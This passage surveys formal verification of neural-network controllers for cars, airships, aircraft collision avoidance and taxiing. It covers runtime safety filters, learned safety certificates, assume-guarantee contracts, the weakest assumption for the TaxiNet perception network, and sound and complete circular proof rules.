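In the first study, a car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the network sets the acceleration from the gap and the difference in speed. The tool found that the larger of two trained networks, with four layers of 64 units, chose forbidden actions for about 3% of inputs, and simulations from those regions ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in those regions. After two rounds, the tool could prove the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, on a scale that ran to 100, where an emergency-braking fallback can take over.

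That check took 124 seconds and covered the whole range of states. For comparison, Teuber and colleagues tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the states. Only one of them proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car would stay safe for 0.1 seconds.

The second study concerned an airship avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space and gave concrete examples in 72 regions. Training and testing had drawn gusts at random, so dangerous sequences almost never came up. The envelope allows any wind within its limits, so the proof had to cover those sequences too.

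The third study used networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. They have six layers of 45 units. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Teuber and colleagues took a published envelope for this problem and checked the networks against it for intruders in level flight, leaving out the advisory that no action is needed. The outcome depended on the advisory that the pilot had already received:

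| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none |
| Do not descend | safe | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 |

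In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network orders a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two safe results do not extend to intruders that are climbing or descending. A partial search of those encounters also found near collisions after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

Although the proof failed, the tool lists all the unsafe regions, so engineers can retrain the network on them, as in the car study, or switch to a fallback there. The method is limited mainly by network size. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units, which is enough for compact controllers like these but far smaller than a perception network. Within that limit, the approach has spread beyond vehicles. *Vancomycert* (2026) similarly splits the verification of a drug-delivery system into a network property and a separate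 formal proof.

### Input-output properties without a closed-loop proof

The requirement in VerSAILLE is an input-output property, which says that inputs from one set must give outputs in another. Earlier researchers had also proved input-output properties of aircraft networks. At least one group derived its properties from the aircraft's motion, so that they guaranteed safety in closed loop, but most of the work used properties without that guarantee. The usual test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that orders drones to turn left or right to avoid a collision. Its designers had compressed a large table of advisories into 45 small networks, which took up about a thousandth of the space. A typical property was that the network orders a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

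Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu reported a more systematic version in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). They ran the networks on about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories, grouped nearby inputs that shared an advisory into regions, and used a verifier to check whether every other point in a region also received the region's advisory. The verifier proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives particular wrong advisories.

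"Safe" here means that the network gives the expected advisory. The proofs do not cover the space between the regions or show that following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart. Păsăreanu and colleagues intended the results as one part of a larger proof of the whole system. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call simple properties of this kind "only sanity checks". They included the motion of both aircraft and proved simplified networks safe within stated limits on acceleration and turning, though the version that orders turns assumed that each aircraft's speed was fixed.

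Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the prototype in closed loop at all the speeds it was designed for. They assumed the most favourable conditions: perfect sensors, advisories followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the near-collision states, one second at a time, to check whether an ordinary encounter could lead to them. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network.

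The search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft still came too close when Bak and Tran replayed such paths without rounding. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone from behind. The drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the network turns it back into it.

Random testing would have missed many such cases. Among 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 near collisions on average, nearly all with a slow drone and a fast intruder. When the altitude difference was also changing, the average fell to 0.07. They proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but only for the system with rounded inputs. Just below that range, at 964 ft/s, they found a near collision in the original system.

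A property can therefore be sensible and proved without preventing a collision. The requirement in VerSAILLE does prevent collisions within its model, because the closed-loop proof determines both its invariant and its formula. The invariant covers every state the system can reach, and the formula allows only actions that preserve the invariant.

### Learning the invariant

More recent work deals with machines for which nobody has an invariant on paper, by training a network to supply one. Such a network, a neural safety certificate, computes a number V(x) for each state x, and the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the certified region. For the braking car, V = v²/(2B) − gap would serve. The certificate has to satisfy two conditions in every state where V(x) ≤ 0:

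- The state is not itself a violation.
- After one step of the fallback, V is still at most zero.

Training alone does not guarantee either condition, and Wang and colleagues describe several ways to verify a certificate afterwards. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. It measures training error over whole sets of states at once, so an error of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

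In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026), Clement, Pierro and colleagues turn a verified certificate into a filter. To train the certificate, they search for whole regions where a condition fails and retrain on states from those regions. An exact verifier then checks both conditions over the entire state space. At run time, the filter calculates the state the proposed action would lead to. If V is at most zero there, the action passes. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The safety proof is the same induction as for the envelope, with a small network in place of the inequality.

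The certified region can be much smaller than it needs to be. Clement and colleagues estimated what share of the states that the fallback can keep safe lie inside it. The share was 97% for a pendulum, 95% for a simple vehicle, 70% for a robot arm and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart. The filter can't guarantee safety from states outside the region, even though many of them are harmless.

The filter was also tested on a one-tenth-scale race car, first in a detailed simulator with randomly placed obstacles. Without the filter, the main controller crashed in all five runs, and the fallback on its own crashed in four. With the filter, there were no crashes, although it overrode the controller 58% of the time on average. A physical car using the same certificate then got past six obstacles on a previously unseen track.

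The fallback crashed in these tests, although the proof relies on it to keep the car safe. The simulator delayed the steering by 0.11 seconds and disturbed the car's picture of the free space around it, whereas the verified model has no delay and holds the width of that space constant. The filter in these tests also braked when it predicted that the car would leave the certified region, a step that is not part of the proved rule. The filter's clean record is therefore experimental evidence from conditions that the theorem does not cover.

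### The dynamics and the measured state

These proofs apply only if the model of the motion is correct, as the crash on the wet road showed, and each model above leaves something out. In the cruise-control study, the car in front never brakes. Clement and colleagues verify their certificate on a neural approximation of the motion, and their theorem requires that approximation to be exact for the fallback throughout the certified region. They suggest adding a margin for the error instead. Mitsch and Platzer add that no guarantee is possible if the real motion can differ from the model without limit, because the fallback also depends on the physics.

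The proofs also assume that the filter knows the true state. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) restates the main result about ModelPlex, the system is safe if the formula is true of the current sensor measurements and control choices. Suppose the braking car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, but its sensor reports 55 m. The check calculates a margin of 15 m, which is more than the 14.35 m that full acceleration uses up, and lets the car accelerate. The filter brakes half a second later, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. A network verified with VerSAILLE could cause the same crash, because it is allowed to output full acceleration when the reading is 55 m.

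## Assume-guarantee contracts and the weakest assumption

The proof about the braking filter assumes that the sensor reading is correct, the brakes can deliver at least 5 m/s², and the obstacle doesn't move. An assume-guarantee contract makes such conditions part of the component's specification. It is a pair (A, G), which means that if the component's surroundings satisfy the assumption A, the component ensures the guarantee G. Engineers can also use the contract to calculate what a part must do before anyone builds it.

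The idea comes from software verification. In the 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare specified a piece of program by a condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold afterwards. These two conditions are not enough when several programs run at once and change the same memory, so in 1983 Cliff Jones added a "rely" condition, which limits what the other programs may do in the meantime, and a "guarantee" condition, which limits what the program may do to them. In 1985 Amir Pnueli applied the same division to temporal logic, a language for statements about how a system behaves over time. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) brought the many later variants into one general theory, in which a contract consists of a set of correct implementations and a set of legal environments. The theory was developed with carmakers and aircraft manufacturers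 in mind, who buy subsystems from different suppliers and often learn only at final assembly that the parts do not work together.

### The braking filter's contract

In this theory, a behaviour is a complete run, with the value of every variable at every moment. A property is the set of acceptable behaviours, and a component M is the set of behaviours it permits. Two connected components permit only the behaviours that both permit, so connecting them means intersecting their sets. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, gives the example of two amplifiers. One permits only behaviours in which y equals x, and the other permits only those in which z equals y. Connecting them leaves the behaviours in which x, y and z are all equal.

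A component M satisfies the contract (A, G) if

A ∩ M ⊆ G

which means that every behaviour that M permits and that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. An older notation for the same condition is the triple ⟨A, M, P⟩. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, define it as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies the property P.

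Suppose the surroundings E satisfy E ⊆ A. Then M ∩ E ⊆ A ∩ M ⊆ G, so the complete system is safe. Different people can establish E ⊆ A and A ∩ M ⊆ G at different times, because E ⊆ A is a fact about the surroundings alone and A ∩ M ⊆ G is a fact about the component alone.

For the original braking filter, with its two options and its threshold of 54.35 m at 20 m/s, the assumption A has seven parts:

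| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Start | The gap exceeds v²/10, the stopping distance at 5 m/s². |
| Brakes | After a braking command, the car slows by at least 5 m/s² until it stands still. |
| Engine | The car never accelerates by more than 2 m/s². |
| Obstacle | It stays where it is, and nothing else enters the gap. |
| Measurements | The measured gap and speed are the true ones. |
| Timing | The filter decides at the start and then at least every 0.5 s. |
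| Access | No command reaches the engine or brakes except through the filter. |

The guarantee G is that the gap stays above zero for the whole run. The untrusted controller is not in the table because the filter must handle anything the controller proposes. The correctness of the filter's own software is not in the table either, because it belongs to M and whoever builds the filter has to prove it.

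Assumption A does not cover the wet road where the crash happened, so the filter did not violate its contract. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of computer-controlled machines, calls a guarantee abstract until its assumptions hold where the machine operates.

Behaviours outside A cannot violate the contract, so adding them all to the guarantee doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. The result is the saturated form, (A, G ∪ ¬A), where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) notes that saturation also leaves the legal environments unchanged. The filter's saturated guarantee is that the gap stays positive or at least one of the seven conditions fails. The formulas below use this form because it gives equivalent contracts the same guarantee.

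When saturation is applied to whole runs, a filter's failure does not count against it if the assumption is broken later in the same run. For example, if a faulty filter causes a crash after ten seconds and the brakes weaken after twenty, the run breaks the assumption, so the crash does not count against the filter. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) avoid this in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*. When they assign blame for test failures, they count a failure against a component if its assumption had held up to and including the moment of the failure.

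### Replacing one filter with another

For contracts in saturated form, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, meaning that its assumption is no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker. A component that satisfies (A′, G′) also satisfies (A, G), so it can replace a component built to (A, G) without a new proof about the rest of the system.

Suppose a supplier offers a filter designed for wet roads, which uses B = 4 m/s² in its formula. At 20 m/s its threshold is 10.25 + 441/8, or about 65.4 m. Its contract has the same guarantee as before, but the brakes need to deliver only 4 m/s², and the initial gap must exceed v²/8.

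The new contract does not refine the old one, because some behaviours in A are missing from A′. Its condition on the brakes is weaker, as refinement requires, but its condition on the start is stronger. At 20 m/s, the old contract covers a car that starts 45 m from the obstacle, while the new one requires more than 50 m.

The filter itself is better than its contract. From 45 m, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², it brakes at once and the car stops after 40 m. It also lets a proposal through only where the old filter would have done so, and with good brakes it therefore preserves the old invariant. The supplier can prove a contract with the following assumption in place of the conditions on the start and the brakes:

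- either the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² and the initial gap exceeds v²/10,
- or the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² and the initial gap exceeds v²/8.

The other five conditions stay the same. Every behaviour in A satisfies the first alternative, so A ⊆ A′. The requirement to avoid a collision is unchanged and now has fewer exceptions, so the saturated guarantee is smaller. The new contract therefore refines the old one, so the wet-road filter can replace the original.

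### Combining contracts and finding a missing one

Suppose the company that makes the brakes guarantees 5 m/s² as long as the brake discs stay below a certain temperature. Composition gives the contract for the filter and the brakes together:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂ )

The pair ensures both guarantees. It needs both assumptions, except in behaviours that the guarantees already rule out. This exception allows one component to discharge an assumption of the other. Weak brakes on cool discs would violate the brake maker's guarantee, so the combined contract no longer has to assume strong brakes. It assumes the filter's other six conditions and cool discs. (If each component's assumption depended on the other's guarantee, the formula alone would not establish either guarantee.)

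The condition about the discs is awkward, because the filter is what heats them. A reckless controller may accelerate again and again, and each time the filter has to brake. The filter's contract should therefore include an obligation to keep the discs cool, and the quotient is the operation that puts it there. Given a contract C = (A, G) for the whole system and a contract C₁ = (A₁, G₁) for the parts that already exist, the missing part must meet

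C / C₁ = ( A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁) )

The missing part may rely on the system's assumption and on what the existing parts guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and keep the existing parts' assumptions true. For the car, the filter may rely on the brake maker's guarantee, and it must prevent collisions and keep the discs below the limit. *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, 2018) gives this formula, called the quotient, for assume-guarantee contracts in general. A contract for the missing part is sufficient exactly when it refines the quotient, so the quotient leaves the builder as much freedom as possible.

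Damera and colleagues tested what happens when a component's requirement leaves out the assumptions of neighbouring components. Their simulated warehouse robot has to reach a dock while keeping 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Perception, localization and the drive are fixed, and each is guaranteed to work only if the robot does not turn too fast. Localization, for example, is accurate at rest only if the robot turned at no more than 1 radian per second during the two seconds before it stopped. A requirement that covers only reaching the dock and keeping the distance does not limit turning speed. A controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second passed every test of that requirement because the tests used ideal components that work at any turning speed. With the actual components in the simulator, the controller reported a successful docking in all nine trials while the robot stood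 0.26 m from the dock.

They also checked 384 safety filters, which they call governors, against both requirements. Of these, 112 met the mission-only requirement, but 88 of those could break the system's requirement when the neighbours performed as badly as their contracts allow. Twelve met the requirement derived from the quotient, and all of them were safe. One of the 88 unsafe designs passed all 30 standard trials in the simulator, but came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 trials at a setting chosen to put the neighbours near their limits.

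The derived requirement also rejected at least 12 safe designs. The quotient refers to the robot's true distance from the worker, which no controller can observe. The formula uses only sets of behaviours and doesn't ensure that a component could satisfy the result using the signals it receives. Damera and colleagues therefore replaced the true distance with the reported distance plus a margin for every possible error, which made the requirement stricter.

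Tools now do much of this algebra. *Pacti* (2023) describes one that computes compositions and quotients for contracts made of linear inequalities. Before the tool could handle the braking contract, the stopping distance would need a linear approximation because it contains v². When the exact quotient is inconvenient, Pacti returns a refinement of it, which is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) applies the same principle to GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic.

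### The weakest assumption

A simple case of the quotient is especially useful for learned components. Suppose we have a complete model M of everything except one component, and the system must satisfy P without any further conditions. The saturated guarantee in the quotient then shrinks to

P ∪ ¬M

The missing component may do anything that satisfies P, and also anything that M would never take part in. These allowed behaviors form the weakest assumption about the component. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe it as both safe, meaning that P holds whenever the assumption does, and permissive, meaning that it excludes no component with which P would hold. "The estimate is always correct" may be a safe assumption about a perception network, but it isn't permissive if some errors are harmless. If a component violates the weakest assumption, the complete model can violate P, so a reported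 violation is never a false alarm about that model.

Each behaviour in the set P ∪ ¬M covers every variable, including those that the missing component neither reads nor sets. Engineers need the assumption in terms of the signals that cross the interface. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes it in that form for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

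The aircraft uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network that estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller turns the estimate into a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35° of the line's direction.

The simplest model divides the taxiway into left, middle and right strips, with the middle strip reaching 2.7 m to either side of the centre line. It also has three headings: left, straight (within about 11.7°) and right, so there are nine possible estimates. The controller goes straight if the estimate puts the aircraft in the middle pointing straight, or in an outer strip already pointing back towards the middle. Otherwise it steers towards the centre line or straightens up. The model includes the controller and the aircraft's motion,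 but not the camera or the network.

The model never reaches an error when perception is perfect, but if the network can return any estimate, two wrong ones are enough to cause an error. The aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight. If the network places it in the left strip, the controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right strip, pointing right. If the network repeats that estimate, the controller turns right again and the aircraft turns too far, which is an error.

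### Computing it step by step

The algorithm works on a finite model whose transitions carry labels, such as a command, an estimate or an update of the true position. It has six steps:

1. Compose the model with an error automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state at the first violation of P.
2. Hide every label that does not belong to the interface, such as the commands from the controller to the aircraft. These transitions remain possible but become invisible.
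3. Propagate the error backwards. If a state can reach the error state through an invisible transition or an update of the true position, it becomes an error state too. The perception component only reads the true position and cannot prevent the update, so the last chance to avoid the error was the estimate before it.
4. Determinize. After a given sequence of visible labels, the model may be in any of several states, and this step merges them into one. If any of them is an error state, the merged state is one too, because the sequence does not guarantee safety.
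5. Complete the result. Wherever a label has no transition, add one to a "sink" state from which everything is allowed. These are sequences that the model never takes part in, the ¬M of the formula.
6. Remove the error state and all transitions into it. The sequences that remain make up the weakest assumption.

For the three-strip taxiway, the assumption has seven states, one for each true situation that the aircraft can get into. All that matters about an estimate is which command it triggers:

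| True position and heading | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight (start) | left strip, pointing left | no change | right strip, pointing right |
| Right strip, pointing right | right strip, straight | error | error |
| Right strip, straight | middle, pointing left | no change | error |
| Middle, pointing left | error | left strip, pointing left | middle, straight |
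| Left strip, pointing left | error | error | left strip, straight |
| Left strip, straight | error | no change | middle, pointing right |
| Middle, pointing right | middle, straight | right strip, pointing right | error |

The assumption allows every sequence of estimates that avoids the cells marked "error". When the aircraft is in the middle of the taxiway and pointing straight, the network may output any estimate. It may also keep outputting "middle, straight" indefinitely while the aircraft rolls along the right strip. Both safety properties still hold, though this behavior might be unacceptable at an airport for other reasons.

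Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe another way to find an assumption, in which a learning algorithm proposes candidates one at a time and a checker tests each against both the known model and the missing component. The search can stop as soon as a candidate settles whether the system is safe, but it needs a model of the missing component. For TaxiNet, this would mean modelling the camera, the network and the weather, which the analysis was meant to avoid.

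### Requirements for single images

The assumption concerns sequences, but most image collections for training and testing consist of separate pictures, each labeled with the true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore extract local specifications, each of which defines what the network may output in one true situation. For each state from which some estimate leads to an error, they list the estimates that do not.

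One specification covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66° to the right. It allows the network to report the middle strip instead of the right strip, or a straight heading instead of a right one. It does not allow both errors at once, because the controller would then go straight and the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

An ordinary accuracy test would count either single mistake as an error, but the local specification allows either one because the controller turns left in each case. If the camera and network together satisfy all the local specifications, they satisfy the weakest assumption and the modelled system is safe. Nobody can prove that they satisfy the specifications for every possible image, but engineers can test individual images. An industrial partner in the study was using the specifications to work out requirements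 for the network.

### How the size grows

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower strips, on a laptop. The headings stayed the same, and the assumptions mention only the estimates:

| Strips | States in the model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

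Each extra strip adds three states to the assumption, so even the largest one is small enough to run as a monitor on the aircraft. But computing the assumption took 28 times as long with 101 strips as with 51, even though this model has only two variables. When models get too large, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that have the same effect on the controller.

The size of TaxiNet makes no difference, because the network is not in the model. The model represents the aircraft's motion very simply, with each command on the three-strip taxiway moving the aircraft exactly one strip or not at all. To cover crosswind drift, the model would have to allow several outcomes for each command.

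### When only the estimates are available

The local specifications refer to the true position, which is known for labelled images, but a moving aircraft has to estimate it with TaxiNet. An onboard monitor therefore needs an assumption that refers only to the estimates. The algorithm produces this assumption in step 2 by hiding the true positions.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding labels never makes the assumption more permissive. This is because with fewer visible labels, more situations look alike and get merged in step 4, and an estimate is then acceptable only if it is safe in all of them.

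In the three-strip model, hiding the true position happens to lose no information. The aircraft always starts in the middle, pointing straight, and each command has exactly one effect, so the monitor can work out the commands from the estimates and the true position from the commands. Seven states can therefore stand for seven true situations.

The advantage disappears if the starting state is uncertain. Suppose the aircraft may start in the left strip pointing left, where only a right turn is safe, or in the right strip pointing right, where only a left turn is safe. The algorithm merges the two starting states, so each of the nine estimates leads to an error from one of them. The assumption therefore allows no estimate, and a monitor based on it would stop the aircraft before it moved. An assumption that also depended on the true position would require only an estimate that triggers the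 correct turn, and a network that estimated correctly would satisfy it.

Crosswind and slippery ground have a similar effect, because the aircraft could then be in more positions after the same estimates. A second source of information, such as another position sensor, can rule some of them out and make the assumption more permissive again. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead replaces the strict assumption for TaxiNet with conditions on probabilities.

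## When separately proved parts may be put back together

For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that the controller and the aircraft's motion are safe if perception satisfies an assumption A. Someone else has to show that the camera and the network satisfy A. Combining the two results into a conclusion about the whole aircraft requires a proof rule. The rule must be sound, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion, but one rule that looks reasonable is unsound.

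### Proofs that form a chain

Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues (2022), in *Assume, Guarantee or Repair*, build their method on the simplest sound rule. With components again written as sets of behaviours, it is:

if A ∩ M₁ ⊆ P and M₂ ⊆ A, then M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ P

The proof is the same as for the filter and its surroundings. Every behaviour of the connected system belongs to M₂, so it satisfies A. It also belongs to M₁, which meets P whenever A holds, so it satisfies P.

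For the aircraft, M₁ is the controller together with the aircraft's motion, M₂ is the camera together with the network, and P is the property that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. M₁ and M₂ form a loop, since every estimate affects where the aircraft goes and therefore what the camera records next. The proof is still not circular, because M₂ has to satisfy A wherever the aircraft is.

Frenkel and colleagues apply the rule to pairs of communicating programs. In one example, M₂ reads a password and sends it to M₁, which doubles it as a simple form of encryption, and P forbids overflow. The proof fails for a password of 2⁶³, so their tool adds a test to M₂ that keeps passwords below that number, and the next attempt succeeds. The assumptions the tool finds are much smaller than M₂. They can also be reused, since any other program whose behaviours lie within the assumption A can replace M₂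 without a new analysis of M₁.

The rule extends to a chain of any length, in which each component relies only on what the one before it guarantees. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) proves that the chain rule is complete as well as sound. This means that whenever the connected system has the property, some series of intermediate guarantees proves it. The proof uses a full description of the first i components as the i-th guarantee. Such a description is as hard to check as the system itself, so completeness does not ensure that a convenient proof exists.

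### Proofs that go round in a circle

The filter and the brakes from the last section don't form a chain, because each guarantee depends on the other. The brake maker guarantees a deceleration of 5 m/s² as long as the discs are cool. Suppose the filter keeps the discs cool by leaving enough time between stops, and calculates that time by assuming the brakes provide that deceleration. Weaker brakes would take longer to stop the vehicle, which would leave the discs less time to cool.

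A filter and its surroundings often depend on each other in this way, because the surroundings react to what the filter lets through. For example, a filter can rule out swerving only as long as other drivers keep their distance, and they may do that as long as the car doesn't swerve.

The obvious rule for such cases would be:

if P₂ ∩ M₁ ⊆ P₁ and P₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ P₂, then M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂

*A Logical View of Composition* points out that this principle is not sound in general. Suppose component M₁ sets its variable x to the value of y and, in the same instant, component M₂ sets its variable y to the value of x. Let P₁ be "x is always 0" and P₂ be "y is always 0". If y is always 0, then so is x, and vice versa, so both premises are true. But the connected system can run with x = y = 1, and then both properties fail.

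The premises rule out one property failing while the other holds, but they allow both to fail together, just as the two brake contracts allow the discs to be hot and the brakes weak from the start.

### A delay and a safe start

The argument becomes valid if each component takes a step to respond and both variables start at 0:

xₙ₊₁ = yₙ, yₙ₊₁ = xₙ, x₀ = y₀ = 0

Both variables start at 0, and if both are 0 at step n, both are 0 at step n + 1, so by induction they are always 0. Neither repair works alone. If the variables start at 1, they stay at 1 even with the delay. Without the delay, both can jump to 1 at any later step even if they start at 0, since each then has the value the other requires.

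Namjoshi and Trefler express the delay with an operator, written here as ▷. The formula q ▷ p, read "q constrains p", means that p holds at each step if q held at all earlier steps. At the first step there are no earlier ones, so p has to hold there unconditionally, which takes care of the safe start. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, the first version of their paper from 2000, already used the operator. The sound circular rule is:

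if M₁ satisfies p₂ ▷ p₁ and M₂ satisfies p₁ ▷ p₂, then p₁ and p₂ hold at every step of the connected system

If some run violated the conclusion, there would be a first step at which p₁ or p₂ fails. Both held at all earlier steps, so the premise about M₁ gives p₁ at this step and the premise about M₂ gives p₂, which contradicts the assumption that one of them fails here.

In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport made a similar change to how they wrote contracts. Their earlier form was "the assumption implies the guarantee", judged over the whole run. Under that form, a faulty filter still satisfies its contract if the brakes weaken after the crash. Their new form requires the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption.

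The car's brake discs take time to heat up, so the filter's builder can try to prove a claim with a delay, namely that the discs are cool now if the brakes were strong at all earlier steps. The brake maker's claim has no delay: the brakes are strong now if the discs are cool now. A rule that Namjoshi and Trefler derive from the work of Kenneth McMillan covers this combination too, provided that every loop of dependencies includes at least one delay. At the first step where anything could fail, the discs are cool because the brakes were strong until then, and the brakes are strong because the discs are cool.

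A circular proof can also be rewritten as a chain. The filter unconditionally satisfies "strong brakes so far constrain the discs to be cool", so that whole statement can serve as A in the simple rule. Both guarantees then follow from A and the brakes together. Namjoshi and Trefler show that, for properties in linear temporal logic, proofs can always be translated in either direction. Circular rules therefore don't prove anything that chains cannot, but they let engineers state each component's obligations the way they think of them. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) gives a circular rule for models with probabilities.

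### Promises that something will happen

Even with the delay, the naive rule fails for liveness properties. Suppose the wiring is still delayed and both variables still start at 0, but P₁ is now "x eventually becomes 1" and P₂ is "y eventually becomes 1". If y ever becomes 1, x becomes 1 a step later, so the first premise is true. The second is true by the same argument. But in the connected system both variables stay at 0 forever, so neither property holds. Two cars at a junction can get stuck in the same way if each waits for the other to go first.

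The proof of the sound rule relies on there being a first step where something fails. The property "x eventually becomes 1" has no such step, because however long x has been 0, it might still become 1 later.

Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, and the sound rule then gives the right answer. Let p₁ be "x has been 1 by step 10", and let p₂ be the same for y. Through step 9, the deadline for y has not passed, so p₂ counts as true even if y has always been 0. M₁ would then have to make x equal to 1 by step 10 without relying on y, which it can't do. The premise is therefore false, so the rule can't be used to prove the requirement.

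McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) extended circular proofs to liveness. In Namjoshi and Trefler's version of the rule, p and q may themselves be statements about the future, such as "y will become 1", but promises made at the same step must be ordered. If M₁ may rely on the promise M₂ makes at that step, then M₂ may rely only on promises from earlier steps. There are none before the first step, so M₂ must keep its first promise without relying on any other. At the junction, one of the cars must therefore have the right of way. McMillan applied the rule to a design for Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order.

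### Whether a circular rule can prove everything that is true

A sound rule may still fail to prove true statements. Namjoshi and Trefler show this with two programs that pass four tokens around in a circle. Each program has a left and a right hand, and all four hands start full. At every step:

- the left hand of M₁ takes what was in the right hand of M₂, and the right hand of M₁ takes what was in its left;
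- M₂ does the same, with the roles exchanged.

All hands stay full, but suppose we want to prove only that both left hands do. We would have to show that M₁'s left hand is full if M₂'s left hand was full at all earlier steps. This is false for M₁ alone, because its left hand is filled from M₂'s *right* hand, which the assumption doesn't cover. So we can't use the rule to prove that both left hands stay full, even though they do.

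The proof for the braking car avoided a similar problem by using an invariant stronger than "the gap is positive". Namjoshi and Trefler allow the same strengthening in a circular proof. To prove that g₁ and g₂ always hold, choose two auxiliary assertions h₁ and h₂ and show that:

- M₁ satisfies (h₂ and g₂) ▷ (h₁, and if h₂ then g₁);
- M₂ satisfies (h₁ and g₁) ▷ (h₂, and if h₁ then g₂).

Suppose that all four assertions held at every earlier step. Then M₁ guarantees h₁ and M₂ guarantees h₂ at the current step. Since h₂ holds, the rest of the first premise gives g₁, and the second premise gives g₂ in the same way. In the token example, h₁ and h₂ are the statements that the right hands are full.

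Namjoshi and Trefler prove that this rule is sound and complete. The auxiliary assertions need only mention variables that the two components share, so a proof about a filter need not refer to the inner workings of the brakes.

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) seems to prove the opposite. Maier starts from the naive circular rule and adds a side condition that determines when the rule may be used. The rule is compositional if neither any single premise nor any part of the side condition refers to both components at once. It is complete if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are true, so that it never rules out a correct argument.

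A lamp and a series of components numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can illustrate the proof. Component i permits the lamp to stay off for ever, or to come on after exactly i steps and then stay on. When two components are connected to the same lamp, it can come on only if they have the same number. Otherwise, the only behaviour both permit is for the lamp to stay off.

Now let P₁ and P₂ both be "the lamp stays off". Each premise then becomes "if the lamp stays off, it stays off", which is true for every pair, but the conclusion is true only if the numbers differ. A sound and complete rule therefore needs a side condition that accepts exactly the pairs with different numbers.

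A compositional side condition depends on a fixed number of yes-or-no questions, each about a single component. With r questions about M₁ there are at most 2ʳ patterns of answers, so among 2ʳ + 1 components at least two must share a pattern. If these are components 3 and 8, the side condition gives the same result for the pairs (3, 8) and (8, 8). But it must accept the first and reject the second, so no such condition exists.

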